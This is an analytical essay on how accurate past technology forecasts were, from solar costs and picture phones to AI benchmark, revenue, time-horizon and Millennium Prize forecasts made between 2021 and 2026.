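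He was writing only four years after the Austrian survey, so this mostly shows that top experts expected more than others did, not how wrong they were. Wise compared forecasts with what happened and found that expertise in a field made no difference to accuracy.

The picture telephone is an example of what Tichy means by diffusion problems. AT&T, the American telephone company, exhibited it at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. In a 1969 study for AT&T, the Institute for the Future predicted that the United States would have three million picture telephones by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. The phones worked and visitors loved them, but they cost far more than an ordinary phone, and few people cared about seeing the other person on an everyday call. Being better at judging exponential growth would not have helped the forecasters, because they misjudged what people wanted.

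Fax machines sold more slowly than forecast. In 1968, when businesses had about 4,000 in use, an executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Early machines were too slow and expensive, and it took until 1987 for sales to reach nearly 300,000 a year.

*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* (2014) argues that much of what Schnaars counted as failure was bad timing, because video calls and computers that double as phones did arrive. Bad timing would have bankrupted a company that built a picture phone factory in 1970, but someone who wanted only a rough idea of life in the next century would have done quite well to believe AT&T's forecasts.

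### Expecting too little

Price forecasts can miss in either direction, so they are a fairer test of bias than a list of inventions. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts that started from earlier years. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models that extend past cost declines. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

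However, all the outcomes come from a single year, so one cause, such as low interest rates, could explain several of the misses.

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the International Energy Agency's forecasts of solar growth against actual growth. The forecasts look like steady lines, and according to strategy+business they lagged the industry's steep growth for 15 years running. Many such projections describe what would follow from particular policies, and the policies then changed. That can excuse an error once or twice, but after a decade of policies changing in the same direction, a forecaster should expect the next change. The repeated underestimates therefore count as a bias, if bias means avoidable error.

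The problem hasn't gone away. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) says that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

Straight-line thinking may explain the agency's charts, but another possible explanation is that experts who understand exponential change lower their forecasts to avoid ridicule. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* quotes Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, who says that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar has already done it.

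### The rule behind the better models

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making aeroplanes falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In symbols:

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Moore: cost = C × e^(−mt)

Here x is the number of units made so far, t is time, and the other letters are constants that a forecaster fits to past data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year and checked its forecasts against later data. Wright's rule did best, and Moore's was close behind.

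The two rules give similar forecasts because production of most of these technologies has grown exponentially. If production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's rule becomes a fixed percentage fall in cost each year, with m = w × g. Suppose cost falls 20% with every doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. After ten years and five doublings, both rules put cost at about a third of its starting level (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Their forecasts differ only when production growth changes. If doublings start to take five years, Wright's rule predicts that cost will fall to 64% of its current level over the next ten years, while Moore's still predicts a fall to about a third.

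Nagy and colleagues also found steady falls of this sort in chemicals, energy and household goods, though computers improve faster. Some of their most accurate forecasts were for beer, aluminium and refined sugar.

Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model cost as a random walk with drift, in which cost falls each year by its usual percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up. They tested this on 53 technologies and found that, after adjusting for the technology and the length of the forecast, the errors followed one common distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how large the error is likely to be.

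*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one of the two rules errs, the other nearly always errs in the same direction and by a similar amount, so neither is a reliable check on the other.

Straight-line thinking can't explain why energy experts put future costs too high, because people who extend falling prices in a straight line expect too much progress. In the example above, a unit that costs $100 now cost about $112 last year. Someone who subtracts the same $12 every year will have it costing less than nothing within nine years, when it would actually cost about $37. The experts behaved more like the students with falling number series, who expected the decline to be gentler than it was. Straight-line thinking could still explain a low forecast of how many panels people install.

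### Amara's law

According to a popular saying, people overrate the effect of a technology in the short run and underrate it in the long run, which seems to reconcile the two kinds of mistake. The saying is usually named after Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, the organisation behind the picture-phone forecast. The idea was around before he became known for it. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a version that compared one year with five or ten, and called it a modern maxim.

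To properly test the saying, or Kurzweil's similar claim, researchers would need to ask the same people to forecast the same technologies at, say, two years and twenty, and check whether the errors changed sign. Nobody seems to have done this with a large set of forecasts. Fye and colleagues come closest, since they looked at both timing errors and time horizons, but they found an even split of errors overall, which doesn't show whether the short-term forecasts were too high and the long-term ones too low.

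Graded records of past forecasts give mixed support to Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Picture phones and fax machines fit the first half but not the second. In 1969, for example, staff at AT&T's Bell Labs thought the picture phone could matter as much as the telephone had. Human hibernation doesn't fit the second half either, since it was still a fantasy 33 years after Kahn and Wiener called it very likely. Solar power doesn't fit the first half, because it exceeded official forecasts from the start.

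Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Straight-line thinking alone doesn't produce this pattern, because when growth is speeding up, a line that continues the latest gain is too low at every horizon. The forecaster also has to start out too optimistic. Suppose 1% of households own a new gadget and ownership doubles every two years, but an analyst expects another 5% of households to buy one every year. The forecast is too high for the first 11 years and too low in year 12, when the analyst expects 61% of households to own one and 64% do.

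| Years after launch | Analyst's forecast | Actual ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 4% |
| 8 | 41% | 16% |
| 12 | 61% | 64% |

The analyst's forecast looks far too high for a decade and then slightly too low. If the gadget had stalled at 4%, as most do, the forecast would have been wrong and nobody would cite Amara's law. The law may have gained its reputation this way, since people tend to apply it to technologies they already know succeeded.

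### What the overestimates and underestimates have in common

The technologies that forecasters overrated were mostly large physical projects, such as moon bases and missile defences, or products that needed millions of people to change a habit. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also expected too much from hydrogen and carbon capture, which both depend on large plants. The clear underestimates were of solar panels and batteries, which factories mass-produce and whose costs people have tracked for decades.

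Albright suggests that computer forecasts were mostly right because the trend was easy to see. By 1967 computers had been getting better and cheaper for years, and each fall in price let more people use and improve them. Schnaars similarly says that accuracy depends less on how fast an industry changes than on whether it keeps changing in one direction. Computer forecasters trusted the trend, while energy experts expected less than a similar trend implied. Forecasters of moon bases had no such trend to go on.

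This pattern is plausible but not firm, and part of it may come from how researchers ask the question. The overestimates come mostly from lists of inventions, which can hardly reveal any other kind of error. The underestimates come from data on costs and quantities, which can reveal errors in either direction. "Physical" is also a poor label for the first group, since a solar panel is as physical as a tank. The size and number of the units probably matter more. Meng and colleagues found that their models forecast lower costs for technologies made of small repeated modules.

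The pattern is also easier to see afterwards. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excludes a product that flopped after three years. In 1969 nobody knew whether the picture phone would build up such a record. Forecasts for young technologies also depend on the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that equally defensible versions of Wright's rule give materially different costs for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, even with the same assumed rate of learning.

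One exception is machine intelligence, which early forecasters expected much too soon, even though other forecasters did best on computers. Forecasters had a long, steady record of computing power, but no record of how much intelligence a given amount of it would produce.

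## Forecasts of AI made in 2021 and 2022

By 2021 forecasters had a record of machines' scores on fixed tests, which Kahn and Wiener had lacked, and organisations were paying people to predict the next scores. Three contests from around that time, with questions set before anyone knew the answers, now have enough results to grade. In all three, forecasters underestimated AI progress on tests of language and mathematics, but they more often overestimated progress on other subjects, from computer hardware to hydrogen.

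### The contest on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the first contest in August 2021. It ran on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts, and anyone who signed up could enter. For each of four benchmarks, entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They assigned probabilities to the possible scores, and Hypermind used a payment rule that rewarded them for giving the odds they actually believed.

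The MATH benchmark consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Ajeya Cotra reports in an August 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best AI system in January 2021 scored about 7%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%. A third benchmark tests whether a system can recognise what happens in videos. The last tests robustness, meaning whether a system still recognises pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it.

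| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the range the forecasters had collectively thought 90% likely. Progress on recognizing altered pictures was slower than forecast, which Steinhardt found somewhat worrying because he counts robustness as a safety property.

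The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise by more each year, from 6.9% when they began to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The odds of a right answer would then roughly double every year, as they do on a new benchmark when progress is steady. Steinhardt was surprised at how bold the forecasts were. Then Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. The odds had risen almost fourteenfold in a year, and the best score was already within two points of the forecast for 2025.

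Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the 2022 forecasts. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and those forecasts would have been too high instead of too low. The 2023 forecasts would have been too low either way, but a single announcement can evidently determine whether a one-year benchmark forecast is too high or too low.

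Better pay and a better entry form would probably not have corrected the forecasts. Between 60 and 70 entrants shared $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, or about $20 each per question, so they may not have tried very hard, and the website limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without those limits, and the group thought there was only about a one in four chance of a score above 50% by then.

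### The second year

In July 2022, a few weeks after the surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from GPT-4, at his 66th percentile. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, did slightly better than Steinhardt.

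Besides extending the curve for MATH, he listed ways researchers might raise the score, such as larger models and better prompts, and guessed how much each would add. He later noticed he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data and that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects. He also points out that two questions are a small sample.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but GPT-4's MMLU score was again far above anything they had thought likely. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had already publicly calculated that combining two existing advances would give about 74%. An entrant who commented on his post suspected that showing the current scores on the website pulled down uninformed people's forecasts. If so, those people made the error Harvey and Reimers call under-adjustment.

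*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Steinhardt for the claim that AI experts underpredicted progress "even more" than forecasters did. In the post, he describes that as his impression from the year before, based on informal hallway conversations, and writes that the new results pointed the other way. The experts who made numerical forecasts, in a tournament described below, did better than the generalist forecasters. He thinks making a formal forecast, with a little money at stake, may have made the experts more careful.

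### The Metaculus tournament

Steinhardt's contest had only four benchmarks. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, how much computing power a dollar would buy, how many papers researchers would post in a given field, and what certain technology companies would be worth.

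Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested these forecasts for bias. Each forecast is a probability distribution, so for each question he could compute

F(x) = the probability the forecast gave to values below x

where x is what actually happened. If a forecast gave an 80% chance to a score below 60 and the score was exactly 60, F is 0.8. When forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are honest, the values of F spread evenly between 0 and 1. When forecasters keep guessing too low, the values bunch up near 1. Prieto reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress.

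Over all 69 questions, the results were consistent with no bias, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though by no more than chance could explain. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the actual value more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

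The forecasts weren't very accurate, either. Metaculus scores a forecast by comparing it with one that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely:

score = log₂(p/u)

Here p is the probability density the forecast gave the actual value, and u is the density under the know-nothing forecast. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the website. Those averages correspond to giving the actual value about 1.6 and 4.5 times as much density as the know-nothing forecast did. A Metaculus employee, commenting on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, thought the comparison unfair because many of the AI questions had closed over a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site.

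He also objected to reading much into the fact that only about 70% of the forecasts beat the know-nothing one. Even perfect odds for the sum of two dice beat a know-nothing forecast only two times in three, because unlikely sums such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up.

Prieto gives several reasons to doubt that AI's effects on the world are lagging behind its surprisingly good benchmark results. One computing measure adds up the power of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, but most of these run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones have none of the chips that AI uses. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before, or very soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis.

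The biggest misses on computing came from a jump in chip prices, which Prieto attributes to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Because those misses had a single temporary cause, they are weak evidence that people overrate progress in hardware. The benchmark misses should be judged the same way, since one run of better language models can raise many scores at once. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but he expected forecasters to have learned from it, as he had.

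A July 2021 analysis of 64 earlier Metaculus questions about AI found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Prieto found no bias in either direction on a separate set of 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the third and most elaborate contest, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Some were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts in one of the subjects.

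According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of their own kind, then joined a group of the other kind and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on it. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about AI systems' results on tests or in competitions. QuALITY, in the table below, tests understanding of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

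| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had been slow to notice Minerva. In their first round of forecasts, submitted around the time of its release, they put only a 5% chance on the best MATH score in 2024 being above 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. At least one participant later cited Steinhardt's contest to the others as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their forecasts a good deal before the end, but their final forecasts were still too low.

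The same tournament's participants made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

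Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which fits the optimism that Tichy found among experts. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

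However, individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done terribly on MATH, where it would have kept the best score at 50%. On carbon capture, where the industry barely grew, it would have been far closer than either group. Expecting little change therefore worked well on average in this tournament, for much the same reason that damping a trend can be sensible, but it failed on the few questions about AI scores.

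The forecast most like the laboratory error can't be checked yet. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists a question about computing spending on the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2030, both groups' medians were between about $100 million and $180 million, while Cotra expected a training run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on her post who looked up the details found that the experts had started much higher and came down after discussion. This spending really has been multiplying, and debating it with other careful people seems to have moved the experts in the wrong direction.

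### How many surprises there were

How bad the forecasts look depends heavily on how closely linked the tournament's four AI outcomes were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and it would be hard to believe that the superforecasters weren't biased. If a single advance had produced all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one, or about 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

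The misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were closely linked, because all three benchmarks consist of written questions and general-purpose language models improved on them at about the same time. Steinhardt's contest also used MATH and MMLU, so its misses partly overlap with the tournament's. The olympiad gold is more independent, because it came two years after GPT-4 and followed the arrival of reasoning models. That makes perhaps two or three independent surprises across the three contests, far fewer than the number of questions with low forecasts.

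Surveys of AI researchers add a little evidence. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Cotra describes their answers as reasonably well calibrated, with games and robotics progressing more slowly than expected and language and programming faster. When researchers were surveyed again in mid-2022, they thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay. ChatGPT came out within months, so this miss involves the same wave of language models.

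*The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that organisations rely on forecasts that "consistently underestimate near-term progress". That is right for language and mathematics benchmarks in 2022, but not for the altered images in Steinhardt's contest or for his and Metaculus's forecasts for 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also finds that a later panel's median forecasts were mostly close on tests related to AI research. The contests don't show a general habit of underrating technology either, since people who thought it very unlikely that an AI would win a mathematical olympiad gold by 2025 also expected at least thirty times more carbon capture than actually occurred.

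## Forecasts of AI made for 2025 and 2026

By mid-2022, anyone who followed AI could see that forecasters had badly underestimated its progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and could adjust their next forecasts. Some people did, and their predictions for 2025 were fairly good. Others kept guessing too low, especially about original mathematics, while one famous scenario overestimated progress.

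### A survey of people who expected rapid progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI's abilities, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI later helped grade the answers. The 421 respondents were far from a random sample. Most came through the social network X or the AI Digest's newsletter, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would cause something as bad as human extinction.

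| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
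| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.)

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, respondents expected the odds of success to triple, but the odds rose more than eightfold. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the odds to nearly triple, but the odds rose by only about two-thirds. The forecasts were much more accurate than in 2022, and the errors were not heavily skewed in one direction.

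The RE-Bench result may make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The winning score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer systems from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. Some respondents forecast too high, giving scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest the tasks allow.

Good forecasts for 2025 don't prove that anyone learned from 2022, because the earlier forecasts came from different people. The survey may have attracted people who would have guessed high in 2021 too. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

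The respondents' worst forecast was for revenue. They expected more from AI than almost anyone, yet they guessed about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the starting number, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also wrote that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

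Respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three. People who believe AI will soon transform the world may find it hard to imagine how little others think about it, though Epoch AI also suspects that respondents just picked round numbers.

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the three were independent, the median forecasts implied about a 12% chance of this, so it was only a mild surprise. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so the respondents were partly predicting the company's choices.

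### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, started a larger project in the summer of 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Members of the public answer the same questions. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the institute can see whether individuals change their minds.

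Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most panellists expected. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

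The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025 more than half a year before Todd joined the panel. So most of the panel, with more evidence, expected less by the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had expected by the end of 2025. The forecasts seem to have depended more on who made them than on when they were made.

FrontierMath was hard to forecast. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the best systems scored 2% when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and people felt that machines would not get past 5% for years. Within months, systems scored 10% to 25%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have measured the past year's growth in the odds of success and extended it by nine months. Starting from 2%, this method gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual result. Starting from 24%, it gives only 55%. Both starting points were defensible, because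 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, in the same month that the measured year began.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times in five. This is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so the invented system with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median answers and average ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040. The ratings use the writer Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and farming a 9.

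| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as rated in summer 2025 | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as rated in spring 2026 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the forecasts for December, more than seven months away.

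The experts and superforecasters seem to have expected exponential rather than linear growth, but at the old pace, although growth had sped up. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 or 3.5 hours in December requires the horizon to double about every seven months, the rate METR first reported for its 50% horizon. From the May figure, doubling every seven months would give nearly 7 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months would give about 12. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. METR's November update put the 50% horizon at about 40 hours, so the panel's December forecasts could hold only if the 80% horizon were more than ten times shorter.

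The forecasts of when the horizon would reach eight hours are stranger. If the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 had been right, and growth had continued at the pace they expected for that year, the horizon would have passed eight hours around September 2027. The median expert said 2030, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. The public's answers imply about seven years. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no one held both views. Still, the answers look like very heavy trend damping, and METR had not reported any slowdown that would justify it.

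Superforecasters have changed their views the most. In 2022 they gave AI much lower odds than the experts did on every test question, but in the spring of 2026 they expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark two years sooner than the experts did. Their average impact rating rose by 0.39, against 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. These changes are modest. Of the panellists who answered both times, 74% stayed within a point of their first rating, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

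The panel also underestimated adoption, but by less. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Broader questions are harder to grade. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer without help. It reports a 28% chance for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A commenter disputes that summary, but even if it is accurate, it is too early to tell whether 23% was too low.

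### When AI would solve a famous problem

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they asked when AI would be able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", and gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems since 2000.

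The researchers estimated when the task would become feasible, not when someone would do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, and the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 27 years, or about 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks on the list, which included wiring a new house and writing a good machine learning paper.

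In December 2024 the team surveyed over 1,000 researchers again, and according to Todd the median answer was about 2054. That is four years later than the previous figure, although the two may not have been calculated in exactly the same way.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system produced the proof, which shows that a solution to the equations can blow up in finite time, forming a singularity. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

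*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the proof settles only the versions of the official problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid, while most people mean the versions without one. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, but the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but notes that it is controversial.

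The second case is less open to dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

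So the researchers' date was about 28 years too late. Question wording can change survey answers a lot. In the 2023 round, people who named a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. But even if the predicted wait for the mathematics result were halved, the date would still fall around 2039. The choice of respondents doesn't easily explain the error either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, which should have made the predicted date earlier.

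The expert panel did better, mostly because its members gave probabilities. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A 60% forecast of something that happens isn't wrong, but spread evenly over fifteen years it amounts to about 6% a year, and the event came within roughly a year. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027.

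Another forecast shows how much the terms matter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Alpöge's proof fails the first condition because he worked with Claude, and OpenAI's has yet to meet the second. Peer review might take a few years, which could make that forecast look more accurate than it was, but a forecast of 2054 would still be too late.

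The same generation of reasoning models that saturated FrontierMath also proved the theorems, and Todd says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results count as one very large forecasting miss, separate from the language-model surprise of 2022.

### A scenario that was too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story told in dated instalments. In it, AI systems take over programming and then, during 2027, become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything. The story includes many numbers that readers could check later.

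In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, give each measure a pace, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, so a simple version of the calculation gives a pace of one-third.

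In February 2026 they found that events overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% after more results came in, and Todd cites a later estimate from the same group of 70% to 90%. If the true figure is 75%, the events of the story's first year took sixteen months.

The results behind this single number varied considerably. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the $18 billion that *AI 2027* predicted. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far slower than predicted. *AI 2027* had the top score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The AI Digest's respondents also forecast too high a score on that benchmark.

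The estimated pace of progress also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. They average within categories first, which gives between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the 80% time horizon, progress was at 104% of the predicted pace measured against the intended curve, but 66% measured against the published curve, which contained a mistake.

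Authors who grade their own forecasts might be lenient, though this pair concluded that theirs had been too aggressive. Todd points out that *AI 2027* describes the date its authors considered most likely, not their median date. Big developments can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today, so the most likely date is usually earlier than the median, and a forecast like theirs should be expected to predict events too early. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

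Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and the score was at 94% thirteen months after he joined the panel. On Lifland and Kokotajlo's scale, that is at least four times the pace he forecast. Most of his colleagues on the panel thought he was too bold, but on this one test his forecast was further off than those in *AI 2027* were on average.

### Scoring all the groups together

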